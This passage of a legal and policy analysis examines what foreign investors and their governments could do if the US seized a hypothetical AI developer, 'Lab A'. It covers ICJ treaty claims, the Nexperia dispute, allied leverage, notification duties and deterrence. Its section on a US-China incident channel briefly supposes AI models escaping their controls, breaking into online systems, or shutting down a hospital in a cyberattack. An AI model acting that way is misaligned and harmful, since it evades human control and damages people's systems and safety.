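Japan would do better to rely on the treaty's ban on "unreasonable or discriminatory measures" that impair its investors' rights or interests in their enterprises or in the capital they have supplied. Japan would not have to prove a taking. It could argue that a permanent takeover does manifestly excessive harm if inspectors could have managed the danger. The United States would answer that the group has lost only value, not legal rights. That answer worked for Spain in *Barcelona Traction*, where the court distinguished a shareholder's rights from its mere interests,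 but it should work less well here because this treaty protects both.

Another provision covers companies in which Japanese investors have a "substantial interest". If the government places such a company under public control, it must treat the company no worse than an American-owned one. Japan could allege discrimination if a rival without Japanese shareholders had crossed the same capability threshold and stayed in private hands, provided that a 10% stake counts as substantial.

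Because the treaty's security exception says "necessary", Japan would also be in a stronger legal position than the Singaporean fund.

South Korea has a similar treaty, signed in 1956. The footnote that may defeat the Korean chipmaker's claim applies to cases under the 2007 trade agreement, including those between the two governments, but not to an ICJ case under the older treaty. The United States might argue that the footnote shows what both countries now think about security, but that seems weak because they could have changed the old treaty and did not. Japan and South Korea could therefore bring claims over $110 billion of the $150 billion that foreigners hold in Lab A.

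### Leaving the court's jurisdiction

The United States has repeatedly withdrawn from the ICJ's jurisdiction after cases went against it. In October 1985, while Nicaragua's case was under way, it ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. It also terminated its FCN treaty with Nicaragua. In 2005, after losing a case about Mexicans on death row, it left the protocol that had given the court jurisdiction over consular disputes.

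In October 2018, while considering another case under the 1955 treaty, the court ordered the United States to ease some sanctions on Iran. The United States announced the same day that it would terminate the treaty. It also withdrew from a protocol on diplomatic disputes, which the Palestinians were using to challenge the move of the American embassy to Jerusalem.

A government planning to seize Lab A could also terminate its treaty with Japan, but it would have to give a year's notice, and Japan could sue during that year. The court kept jurisdiction over both Iranian cases because Iran had filed them before the treaty ended.

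The 2018 order came less than three months after Iran filed that case. Unlike a tribunal under the Korean trade agreement, the ICJ can tell a government to suspend the disputed measure, and its interim orders are binding. But Japan could do little if the United States ignored such an order. The UN Security Council can act to enforce the court's judgments, but the United States has a veto, which it used in 1986 after losing to Nicaragua. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that American courts do not have to apply an ICJ judgment unless Congress has made it domestic law.

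### Would Japan sue?

Japan seems never to have started a case at the ICJ. The best evidence of how it might behave is its response to the blocking of Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel. President Biden blocked the $14.9 billion deal on national security grounds in January 2025, although Japan is one of America's closest allies. Japan's prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, told Biden that businesses in both countries had strong concerns, but Japan did not go to the ICJ.

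Nippon Steel sued in the American courts and kept negotiating. In June 2025 President Trump let the deal proceed after the company agreed to give the government a "golden share", which carries vetoes over decisions such as closing plants or moving the headquarters. The Japanese company accepted a form of state control over its American business because it wanted the business more than a legal victory, and SoftBank might well make the same choice.

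A takeover of Lab A would be a more serious injury than a blocked purchase, because the Japanese group has already invested its money. Even so, Japan would be unlikely to sue before spending a year or two on diplomacy.

### The intervention at Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, took a majority stake in 2019. Nexperia produces most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain and ships them to China, Malaysia and the Philippines, where other plants cut, package and test the chips.

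In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. American officials then prepared to extend the restrictions to companies at least half-owned by a listed one, which would include Nexperia. In June 2025 they indicated to the Dutch foreign ministry that Nexperia would probably have to replace its chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, to get an exemption, according to a report of the conversation described in Orrick's *China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026).

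The Dutch government says it acted because of what Zhang was doing. According to the timeline that Vincent Karremans, then minister of economic affairs, gave parliament, *Beantwoording verzoek over tijdslijn* (2025), his ministry was first warned on 18 September that Zhang was improperly moving money, technology and knowledge to a foreign company that he controlled and largely owned. There were also advanced plans to close or shrink Nexperia's European factories and research sites. Karremans decided in principle to intervene on 25 September and signed the order on 30 September.

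Karremans used the Goods Availability Act, an emergency law from 1952. For a year, Nexperia needed his permission to move parts of the company or dismiss executives, and he could block decisions that might harm its production or knowledge. Ordinary production could continue. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Bedrijfslevenbeleid* (2025), he insisted that he had not taken control of Nexperia and was only acting as a supervisor.

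On 1 October some of Nexperia's directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, the company disputes division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. The Chamber suspended Zhang the next day. After a hearing, it appointed a director with a deciding vote and put all but one of Wingtech's shares under an independent administrator. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025) describes these proceedings as completely separate from the order. They were legally separate, but the state joined the case to explain its order and the public interests at stake.

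China responded on 4 October by requiring a licence to export chips from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Customers ran short of chips, and some stopped production. On 1 November the United States and China announced that exports would resume as part of a wider trade deal, and the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year from 10 November. Dutch officials held talks in Beijing on 18 and 19 November, and Karremans suspended his order on the 19th. Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved production equipment or knowledge between its sites.

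Nobody has established that the Dutch reason for intervening was a pretext, although Wingtech calls the intervention "geopolitical bias". In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber found valid grounds to doubt that Nexperia had been properly managed, and ordered an investigation into both the former management and Wingtech's later conduct, according to Evertiq's *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia governance* (2026). However, the Dutch order came on the same day as the American ownership rule, and the government told the court it had been preparing the order in advance of that rule. Wolters Kluwer suggests that the Netherlands may have acted under American pressure.

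Both accounts could be true. American restrictions would also have threatened Nexperia's supply of chips, so the Dutch government could have wanted to satisfy Washington and still been sincerely concerned about supply.

### Wingtech's claims

Wingtech says that the intervention cost it and its investors more than $8 billion and that it will seek this sum under the China-Netherlands investment treaty. It paid about $4.5 billion for Nexperia.

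Reports differ on whether the arbitration has begun. Wolters Kluwer wrote after the suspension in November 2025 that Wingtech had "reportedly filed a notice of arbitration", which started the treaty's six-month negotiation period. But in May 2026 NL Times' *Chinese owner of Nexperia demands $8 billion from Netherlands over government takeover* reported only that Wingtech "will commence" proceedings, and Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference* described the case as still in preparation.

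Wingtech most likely gave notice of a dispute in late 2025, waited six months and then announced that it would go ahead with arbitration. Accounts of the conflict from as late as November 2026 cover the court cases in China and Amsterdam but mention no treaty tribunal, so the arbitration had probably made little progress by then, if it had started.

The claim has a serious weakness. Onno Hennis, a lawyer quoted by Techzine, thinks the Dutch could blame most of the loss on the Enterprise Chamber, which acted almost immediately after the minister. A state is responsible for its courts under international law, but an investor challenging a court ruling usually has to show a denial of justice, which is harder to prove than unfair treatment by a minister. China's retaliation may also have helped the Dutch defence. Wolters Kluwer points out that if the Netherlands pleads necessity, it can cite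 the chip shortage as proof that Europe's supply was in danger.

Wingtech has moved faster in China, where in May 2026 it disclosed a lawsuit in Guangdong against three Nexperia companies and three Dutch executives. It sued under a law that lets Chinese companies sue anyone who helps carry out discriminatory foreign measures. Wingtech wants about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) in damages and a court order making Nexperia get the Dutch measures lifted or, if it can't, hand over its businesses without payment. Orrick thinks the suit is probably meant to force Nexperia to negotiate.

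In August, Wingtech announced that a Chinese court had frozen Nexperia's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries, as IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* reported on 1 September 2026. In November, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw claims in the Chinese case or face penalties of up to €300 million, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. Wingtech said that it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. In the same month, Nexperia began its own case against Wingtech in Amsterdam. Wingtech says Nexperia is seeking $2 billion.

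### What moved the Dutch government

Karremans suspended his order 46 days after China restricted exports. No tribunal existed yet, and the treaty's negotiation period still had months left. He did not mention the treaty in his letter to parliament or in his timeline. A government would seldom admit that a threatened lawsuit had influenced it, but a claim that might take five years seems unlikely to have been urgent in November 2025.

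In the letter, Karremans connected the suspension to chip exports. He wrote that China seemed to be granting licences, and that he was relying on it to keep doing so and on the chips arriving. The Standard's *Wingtech seeks 8 billion yuan damages in new suit against Nexperia* states the link more directly, reporting that China agreed to ease its controls "in exchange for" the suspension.

The order also mattered less by then. The Enterprise Chamber had removed Zhang and taken away Wingtech's votes, and Karremans wrote that he saw no sign of the earlier conduct continuing. The American rule that had made Zhang's removal urgent was also on hold. China's export restrictions were probably the main reason for the suspension, but China might have had to press much harder if the order had been the only thing keeping Wingtech from regaining control.

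Wingtech still does not control Nexperia. The investigation could last until August 2029, according to IO+, and the court's measures will stay in place until it ends. According to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, the court-appointed managers have proposed that Wingtech keep the Chinese operations and only a minority of the rest, which Wingtech calls an expropriation. China could bargain with a minister over his order, but he could not change an independent court's ruling.

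The pressure was expensive for the investor too. Wingtech's revenue fell by 93% in the first nine months of 2026, mostly because of the struggle over Nexperia, and its shares have lost more than 70% of their value this year.

### Who has this kind of leverage over the United States?

China's pressure worked quickly because the Chinese government could block exports of Nexperia chips that passed through Chinese plants, and Nexperia's customers could not easily replace those chips. Some countries that invest in American AI developers also control things the industry badly needs.

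| Home state | What it could withhold | What the United States could do in return |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Advanced memory for AI chips | Raise tariffs, reduce military support |
| Japan | Chemicals and equipment for making chips | Raise tariffs, reduce military support |
| Taiwan | Most of the world's advanced AI chips | Delay arms sales |
| UAE and Qatar | Investment capital, sites for data centres | Refuse licences for AI chips, reduce military support |
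| Singapore | Investment capital | Raise tariffs, restrict AI chips |

A home government's leverage doesn't depend on the size of the investment. Taiwan's TSMC planned to take only a small stake in Anthropic, but TSMC makes most of the chips that American developers use to train their models. South Korea's SK hynix is the leading supplier of the memory those chips need. If either government stopped exports, American developers would be affected within weeks, and replacing the supply would take years.

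But if the home government restricted exports, the exporter would lose its best customers, and the shortage would hurt every AI developer, including the one whose shareholders the government was trying to help. China could restrict exports from Nexperia's own plants, but Japan has no similar leverage over Lab A, except perhaps through data centres that the company uses in Japan.

Japan has used exports as pressure before. In July 2019 it tightened controls on three chipmaking materials that South Korea needed, after South Korean courts ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers. Japan said its reason was security, not retaliation, and kept the controls until 2023. But Japan did not depend on South Korea for its defence.

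The United States does give way when the pressure is strong enough. In April 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, which are metals used in motors, weapons and electronics, and in October it threatened much wider restrictions. In a trade deal a few weeks later, the United States agreed to suspend the ownership rule that had applied to Nexperia.

China also protected one of its own companies in America. When Congress required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban, China already had export controls on technology like the app's recommendation algorithm, so a full sale needed China's approval. The deal that closed in January 2026 left ByteDance with just under 20% of the new company, which uses the algorithm under licence. But Chinese investors have no known large stakes in the leading American AI developers, and China would have little reason to defend the owners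 of Lab A.

### Why an ally might stay silent

Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, and both host tens of thousands of American troops. In May 2025 Japan's finance minister, Katsunobu Kato, said that Japan could use its more than $1 trillion in US government debt as leverage in trade talks. Two days later he said that Japan was not considering doing so.

A seizure of Lab A would give the investor's home government another reason to stay silent, because whoever controls the company decides which countries may use its models. The June 2026 order that kept Anthropic's newest models from foreign nationals would have applied to Japanese and Korean companies as much as to Chinese ones. An ally that wanted access for its banks, hospitals or armed forces might not risk that access over one investor's losses.

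The investor may not want its home government's help either. SoftBank has other large businesses in the United States, and its founder, Masayoshi Son, has worked to stay on good terms with Trump. If the US government kept Lab A running and gave it large contracts, SoftBank might make money from the takeover.

An ally might also believe the official reason for the seizure. American officials could show their Japanese counterparts classified test results that they would never give a tribunal. If the danger was real, Japan might be relieved that someone had acted. Even if the danger was invented, Japan might prefer not to say so, because it may later want to cite national security when it intervenes in a foreign-owned company.

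Allies do sometimes speak up for their companies and workers. In September 2025 American immigration officers detained more than 300 South Koreans at a battery plant that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia. Seoul negotiated their release within about a week, and President Lee Jae-myung warned that Korean companies would hesitate to invest in the United States. American officials later clarified that such workers could enter on short-term business visas to install equipment. But this was a fairly easy concession because the United States wanted the factory finished, whereas giving up control of Lab A would be much harder.

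Suppose a control-share seizure cuts Lab A's share price by 10%, which costs the Japanese group $10 billion. If there is a 5% chance that Japan sues, a 40% chance that it wins and a 50% chance that the United States then pays in full, the expected cost to the US government is $10 billion × 5% × 40% × 50% = $100 million. That is a third of the middle estimate of $300 million for the Singaporean fund, even though the fund's stake is only one-fifth the size of the Japanese group's. If the chance that Japan sues were 50%, the expected cost would be $1 billion.

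## Duties to notify allies and international bodies

If the United States took over Lab A, Japan would learn of it from the news within minutes but might wait much longer for an official explanation it could check. A notification duty would require the US government to write that explanation early and send it to other governments or an international body. Nobody could use the notice to stop the seizure, but it might make a seizure based on a pretext harder to defend.

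### How a notice could restrain a government

A government that has to give its reason for a seizure early will find it harder to change that reason later. In *Seda*, the tribunal let Colombia invoke security years after it had seized the land. If Colombia had sent the US government its reasons at the time and not mentioned security, the investors could have used that notice against it.

Suppose officials notify Japan that Lab A's newest model can help a novice make a biological weapon. If they later tell a tribunal that the real danger was cyberattacks, the investors can compare the two accounts. An incomplete notice can also be useful evidence. In the Anthropic litigation, the Defense Department had not told Congress about milder measures, and Judge Lin counted that against it.

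A foreign government may also be able to judge the US government's reason for a seizure. Japan, South Korea and Singapore all have public institutes that test AI models. Their staff could ask what the American tests measured and whether anyone had tried restricting the model first. US officials could ignore these questions more easily from a shareholder than from an ally whose chips or bases they need.

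The notice would also predate any claim, since a shareholder usually can't file one until about six months after a seizure. But vague wording such as "to protect national security" could remove most of these benefits, because it is consistent with almost anything a government might say later.

Even a good notice would probably add little to the expected cost of a seizure. In the case where Lab A's share price falls by 10%, suppose the notice raises the chance that Japan sues from 5% to 10%, and the Singaporean fund's chance of winning from 30% to 40%. Each change adds $100 million to the US government's expected cost, for a total of $200 million, or 0.02% of Lab A's value.

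### Duties that already exist

Governments have accepted notification duties in several fields where they are reluctant to accept outside control.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Content | Consequence of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan–South Korea investment treaty (2002) | A measure under the treaty's exceptions that departs from its promises | Before the measure takes effect, or as soon as possible afterwards | Sector, treaty article, legal authority, short description, motivation or purpose | None stated |
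| GATT decision on security measures (1982) | A trade measure taken for security reasons | None | Information "to the fullest extent possible", except security secrets | None stated |
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Article 4(3) | Suspension of rights in a public emergency | Immediately | Rights suspended, reasons, and later the end of the suspension | Criticism from a UN committee |
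| European Convention on Human Rights, Article 15 | Suspension of rights in a war or public emergency | None stated, but the court expects promptness | Measures, reasons, and later their end | The state may be unable to rely on the emergency |
| Nuclear accident convention (1986) | A radioactive release that could affect safety in another country | "Forthwith" | Time, place, likely cause, details of the release | No penalty |
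| International Health Regulations (2005) | An event that may be an international health emergency | 24 hours after assessing it | Known facts, then case numbers and laboratory results | No penalty, but the World Health Organization (WHO) can use other sources |

Only the Japanese clause is about foreign investors. Most of Japan's investment agreements contain such a clause, which is unusual, according to Nadakavukaren and Polanco Lazo. The version in the treaty with South Korea could help expose a pretext because a government must state the "motivation or purpose" of the measure. It also forbids a government from using such a measure "as a means of avoiding its obligations". Japan's 2007 treaty with Cambodia is weaker because it requires only a "reasonable effort" to describe the measure and doesn't require the government to give its reason.

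Even under the stronger version, a government owes notice only if its measure doesn't conform to the treaty's promises. In Lab A's case, a government that had taken control shares from American owners would say that it had broken no promise to foreigners and had nothing to notify. The United States has no such notice clause in its 1953 treaty with Japan, and there seems to be none in the security exceptions of its agreements with South Korea and Singapore. Those two agreements may contain more general provisions for each side to share information, but the security exception overrides the rest of the agreement.

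GATT members adopted the *Decision Concerning Article XXI of the General Agreement* in 1982, a few months after the European Economic Community restricted imports from Argentina during the Falklands War. They put off any formal interpretation of the security exception and agreed instead to keep each other informed. They added that countries affected by a security measure kept their full rights. The decision probably still applies, because the current version of the GATT, as reproduced by legalguide.ie, carries over "other decisions" of the members.

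The trade rules on services, as reprinted by the Jean Monnet Program (2025), contain a similar duty and also require notice when a measure ends. But the takeover of an American company isn't obviously a trade measure. An order like the one in June 2026, which kept Anthropic's newest models from foreign nationals, is closer to one, though these rules mostly protect foreign suppliers rather than foreign customers.

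Human rights treaties have a more developed notification system. *Emergency and Escape*, by Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, explains how it works under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A government facing an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation" may suspend, or derogate from, some rights. It must tell the UN secretary-general which rights it has suspended and why. The secretary-general passes this on to the other parties, who may challenge the suspension before the UN Human Rights Committee.

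The covenant doesn't protect property, so a government could seize a company without having to notify anyone under it. The duty to notify would apply only if officials also restricted other rights, for example by detaining the company's leaders without the usual safeguards. The European Convention's first protocol does protect property, but a British or French government would probably argue that its takeover was lawful and that it didn't need to suspend any of its obligations.

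Uruguay's military government gave little detail when it notified the UN of an emergency in 1979, stating that the emergency's existence was "a matter of universal knowledge". It had banned many politicians from political activity for fifteen years. In *Landinelli Silva v. Uruguay* (1981), the Human Rights Committee said that the right to take emergency measures might not depend on a formal notice, but that a government relying on an emergency had to describe the facts in enough detail. Uruguay had not done so, and the committee found that the ban violated the covenant.

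The best example of a notice leading other states to act comes from Greece. Army officers seized power there in April 1967 and suspended parts of the European Convention, citing a communist threat. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case before the European Commission of Human Rights. The commission found that there had been no emergency and that Greece had taken too long, more than four months, to give its reasons. Greece left the Council of Europe in December 1969, shortly before the other members could suspend it. The case did some damage to the regime's standing, but the officers and their allies stayed in power until 1974.

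The duties on nuclear accidents and disease mostly require governments to report the danger itself rather than their response to it. After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union made no public announcement until the evening of the 28th, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Governments agreed on the notification convention within five months. It lets each government choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and a government might want a similar exemption for military AI.

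Under the health regulations, a government must notify the WHO if it answers yes to at least two of four questions, such as whether an outbreak is serious and whether it might spread abroad. Another provision is closer to what a check on seizures would need. A country that significantly restricts international travel or trade beyond what the WHO recommends has 48 hours to report the restriction and its health rationale, and must also supply the relevant scientific information. The WHO can ask the country to reconsider but can't force it to.

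### Canada's proposals for NAFTA

Canada tried to write duties of this kind into NAFTA in the early 1990s. The book edited by Sauvant and colleagues reprints the wording. A government relying on the security exception would have had to determine that its measure was "directly related and essential to" one of a short list of purposes, and to publish that determination promptly in its official journal. The list included supplying its armed forces and carrying out agreements against the spread of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

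Except in an emergency, the government would also have had to consult the other two before acting. It would have had to choose the measure that interfered least with their rights and keep it in place no longer than necessary. In April 1992 Canada added a right to consultations for any government that suspected another of using the exception as a disguised restriction on trade or investment.

Mexico accepted the April language in May, but the negotiators had dropped it by 4 August. The released drafts don't show who objected or why, though a duty to consult first would have fitted badly with the American view that the exception was self-judging.

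In Lab A's case, Canada's text would have required the US government to give a much more specific justification than "national security". The government might have had to publish a statement that control of the company's board was essential to carrying out an agreement against biological weapons. Officials could probably have connected the model to such an agreement, but they would have had more trouble explaining why control of the board was essential. They could have avoided the consultation by calling the situation an emergency.

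### Whether governments send the notices

The best evidence on compliance comes from human rights treaties, because scholars have counted the notices given under them. Hafner-Burton and colleagues studied the covenant and the European and American conventions from 1977 to 2007. Counting each year separately for each country, they found 1,193 cases in which a country bound by at least one of the treaties had an emergency. The country derogated in only about 20% of these cases. The other 80% were not all breaches, since a government can handle many emergencies without suspending anyone's rights.

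More worryingly, governments that face fewer checks at home are less likely to file. Stable democracies had roughly twice the odds of derogating that other countries had, and so did countries whose courts could review the executive's decisions. In a model that combined the two features, countries with neither had only about a quarter of the odds of countries with both. The study's explanation is that a government expecting trouble from voters and judges files a notice to buy time, by persuading them that its measures are lawful and temporary. A government that doesn't fear them has little reason to file.

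This weakens the case for notice as an outside check, because outside checks matter most when a country's own courts no longer restrain its government. Foreign pressure doesn't seem to make up for this weakness. The study found that countries that received more aid from the United States and the European Union, or traded more with them, were no more likely to derogate. The United States is not among the 33 countries listed as having derogated from any of the three treaties.

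Governments that file derogation notices often complete them properly. In an average year of derogation, about 89% of a country's notices named the suspended rights and 86% gave an expected duration. But some governments file so often that the notices become meaningless. Peru alone accounted for 264 of the 586 derogations in the study's full list.

Where courts are strong, a notice of derogation can help people challenge the measure it covers, as a British case shows. After the September 2001 attacks, Britain derogated from the right to liberty so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In December 2004 the country's highest court struck down the derogation order. Most of the judges accepted that there was an emergency, but they held that it didn't justify locking up foreigners while British suspects who posed a similar threat stayed free. The detainees succeeded because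 they had a formal order to challenge and independent judges to hear them. Lab A's investors would want to argue similarly that even a real danger did not require the measure taken against the lab.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments restricted people's movements at about the same time, which makes it easier to compare who gave notice. Helfer (2021), in *Rethinking Derogations from Human Rights Treaties*, cites a count from early May 2020, when half of the 24 parties to the American convention had formally suspended rights, compared with 10 of the 47 parties to the European one and 14 of the covenant's 173. Twelve of those 14 had also filed under a regional convention, so ten of the 22 governments that had notified a regional body had not told the UN. Those ten had already admitted to suspending rights, and a second letter would have taken them very little effort.

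*Pandemic Pass?* (Chaudhry, Comstock and Heiss, 2024) followed 139 countries until June 2021. More than 100 countries declared emergencies, but only 23 derogated from the covenant. Some of the others may have relied on provisions that allow governments to limit movement for public health without derogating.

The study estimates that a country that had derogated had an 86–89% chance of no problems with time limits on its emergency measures, compared with about 66% for a country that had not. It found no measurable difference in violations of the rights that governments may never suspend, such as freedom from torture, and notice did little to prevent abusive enforcement. The study doesn't claim that notice caused the better time limits. Governments that planned to keep their measures short may have been more willing to file notice.

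Earlier research was less encouraging. *Do governments mean business when they derogate?* (Neumayer, 2013) examined whether governments violated rights more during emergencies that they had officially notified. According to Chaudhry and colleagues, it found that even governments that derogated were more likely to violate people's physical safety, for instance through torture, so a notice evidently doesn't prove that a government will behave well.

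Technical notices can fail too. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. No government reported an accident. Scientists later concluded that the most likely source was the Mayak nuclear plant in the southern Urals, but Russia denied that anything had gone wrong there. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to be dangerous, so Russia could have argued that even an accident at Mayak would not have triggered the duty to notify. Other countries at least had instruments that could detect the release, but they would have no such way to find out whether a secret test of an AI model had taken place.

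### Whether any AI arrangement would require notice

No current international arrangement on AI seems to require a government to tell anyone that it has seized a developer.

The newest channel is between the United States and China. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council used nearly the same words but kept the term AI. The two governments also agreed to hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next round due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

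VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* noted at the time that neither government had explained what counted as an incident, how the US-China alert channel would work or which agencies would use it. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, the two countries were still developing the channel on 12 November, and it would cover serious incidents involving each country's models.

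Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to deal with accidents and attacks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo adds that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

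Neither a change in who controls Lab A nor a bad laboratory test result is an incident of this kind, but the channel might still produce some indirect evidence. If US officials claimed that Lab A's model had escaped its controls and was attacking computers around the world, and China had received no alert, people would reasonably ask why. The lack of an alert would be much weaker evidence if the claimed danger was only a capability, because the United States would have good reason to keep that from China.

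Ten governments, counting the European Union as one, launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The members include the United States, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, so the network would reach the home governments of investors holding $130 billion of Lab A. The institutes voluntarily share methods and have tested models together, but they have no duty to report what their governments do. American staff might tell foreign colleagues informally that a test had shown nothing alarming, but they would be taking a risk because they work for the government that seized the company.

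Under the G7's reporting framework, which the OECD has run since February 2025, companies that develop AI voluntarily answer a questionnaire about how they assess risks, secure their models and govern themselves. Any report Lab A filed before the seizure could be useful evidence, because it would describe what the company knew about its models and how it handled dangerous ones. After the seizure, the new board would decide whether to file another.

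The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a treaty that requires governments to report regularly on how they carry it out. But the first report can come as late as two years after a country joins, and the convention lets governments leave out activities that protect their national security. A pretextual seizure would fall almost exactly within that exception. The United States signed the convention in September 2024 but doesn't seem to have ratified it.

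### Objections to a duty to notify

Governments would have some good reasons to resist a new duty to notify. For example, a notice could reveal too much about a dangerous model. If the United States told several governments that Lab A's model could help design a pathogen, and explained how American scientists had established this, some of the details would probably leak.

Most existing duties let governments leave out secrets or ask for very little detail. A notice about Lab A could name the general danger, the legal authority for the takeover and the milder measures officials had considered, without describing the tests. Leaving out the tests would protect an honest government's secrets, but Japan then couldn't confirm that the danger was real, which would make a dishonest government harder to catch. The list of milder measures would still help the investors, and officials could usually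 provide it without revealing much about the model.

A rival government such as China might also try to steal an unusually capable model, or speed up its own work, if it learned that the United States had taken control of the model. But nobody could hide the takeover of a trillion-dollar company, and if US officials did not explain their reasons, China might assume something worse, such as a secret weapons programme.

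This objection is much stronger against notice given before a seizure. A leak could give Lab A's staff time to copy or delete the model. Advance warning would also let governments that own shares in the company sell before the price fell, as Singapore could through its state fund. Notice within a few days after the seizure would avoid both problems, but it would come too late for an ally to suggest a milder measure.

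Officials may see any duty to explain themselves as an invitation to foreign interference. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials "naturally" viewed American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Many in Washington would probably be just as suspicious of a foreign demand to justify the seizure of an American company.

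Notifying other countries does not give them a veto, and Japan or South Korea could apply pressure without being notified. The duty is also meant to allow some interference, since a government that wants an outside check has to let outsiders ask questions. The objection to interference is stronger against Canada's requirement to consult before acting, because other governments could use the consultation to delay a response to a real emergency.

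Allies might also approve of the seizure, which would do no harm if the danger was real. But if the government had invented it, allies might still stay silent to keep their access to Lab A's models, and US officials could then present the silence as agreement. A dishonest government could also use the notice at home, in the way Hafner-Burton and colleagues describe, to persuade voters and judges that the crisis was genuine.

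Publishing the notice, as Canada wanted, would help somewhat, because scientists, journalists and former employees could then challenge the stated reason even if Japan preferred not to. Sending it to many governments would also make it more likely that at least one objected. Denmark and Norway could take Greece to court at little risk to themselves because they didn't depend on Greece for anything important. Few, if any, allies of the United States are in the same position.

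## Whether these checks deter seizures

A few of Lab A's foreign shareholders might eventually win compensation, and some of their governments might protest. These consequences could prevent a seizure only if the people planning it considered them beforehand and wanted to avoid them.

### What deterrence requires

The prospect of an arbitration award can deter a leader from seizing an AI developer only if the leader knows an award is possible, expects one to be made, and either bears the cost or cares about whoever does. Lauge Poulsen and Emma Aisbett, two scholars of investment treaties, found that many developing countries ignored the risks of these treaties until an investor sued them. American officials know the treaties better because they drafted many of them. But the United States has never lost a publicly known case, and a small group planning a political seizure might not ask the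 State Department's lawyers about the risk.

Even a well-advised president might not care much about an arbitration award. If the seizure happened in the second half of a term, the award would almost certainly come under a successor. The Treasury would pay it, and less than four hours of federal spending would cover $3 billion, the middle estimate for the loss of the Singaporean fund's whole stake. A government that valued control of Lab A at 1% of the company's market price, or $10 billion, would still think the seizure worthwhile.

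Expected awards therefore look too small to deter a seizure by themselves. Defenders of investment treaties would answer that a government that breaks its promises loses more by frightening off investors and lenders than by paying awards.

### Treaties, expropriation and investment

Nobody can count the seizures that a treaty prevented. Researchers can't easily measure the risk of seizure either, and Yackee (2014) argues that ready-made indexes of political risk are of limited use for this. The historical record doesn't clearly show that treaties deter seizures. Developing countries expropriated foreign companies most often in the mid-1970s and had largely stopped by the mid-1980s, before governments signed most of their investment treaties in the 1990s.

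Most studies test whether treaties increase foreign investment rather than whether they deter seizures. If a treaty makes expropriation less likely, investors should be more willing to invest in the country. But increased investment is at best indirect evidence of deterrence, because a treaty could also attract investors by promising them compensation, without making a seizure any less likely.

A bigger difficulty is that countries that sign treaties differ from those that don't. A government that signs one has often just cut taxes, sold state companies and opened its markets, and any of these changes could attract investors. Governments also tend to sign treaties with countries whose companies already invest there.

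Hallward-Driemeier (2003), in *Do bilateral investment treaties attract foreign direct investment?*, found that by 2000 treaties covered half of the investment from rich countries in developing ones. This was because more pairs of countries had signed treaties; those that signed gained little extra investment. Treaties also seemed to complement good domestic institutions rather than replace them. If so, a treaty would be less useful to anyone relying on it after domestic courts have failed. However, Busse, Königer and Nunnenkamp (2010), in *FDI promotion through bilateral investment treaties*, accounted for many governments opening their economies anyway and still found that treaties increased investment. They also found some evidence that treaties could make up for weak institutions.

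Stronger treaties should have more effect than weak ones, but the evidence on this also conflicts. Walter (2017), in *Do Bilateral Investment Treaties Attract Foreign Direct Investment?*, graded 1,676 treaties by the strength of their procedures for settling disputes and found more investment under the stronger ones. Yackee (2008), in *Bilateral Investment Treaties, Credible Commitment, and the Rule of International Law*, did a similar analysis of about 1,000 treaties and found little evidence that stronger ones attracted more investment.

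The largest meta-analysis of this research is *Does Investor Protection Increase Foreign Direct Investment?* by Brada, Drabek and Iwasaki (2020). It covers 2,107 estimates from 74 studies, with data from 1970 to 2017. The average effect of investment treaties on foreign investment was so small that they treated it as zero, but they could not rule out a positive effect that current methods are too imprecise to detect.

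They also found that researchers were more likely to publish positive results. Bellak (2015), in *Economic Impact of Investment Agreements*, had found the same bias in a smaller set of 40 studies. His raw averages suggested that a treaty raised investment by 4% to 13%. After he corrected for the bias, the figure for yearly investment flows fell to 2.3%, which he considered economically negligible.

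The investment data are poor. Official figures omit money that a foreign company borrows locally, and they often record investment as coming from the holding company's country. But if treaties had a large effect, it would probably still have shown up somewhere in 74 studies.

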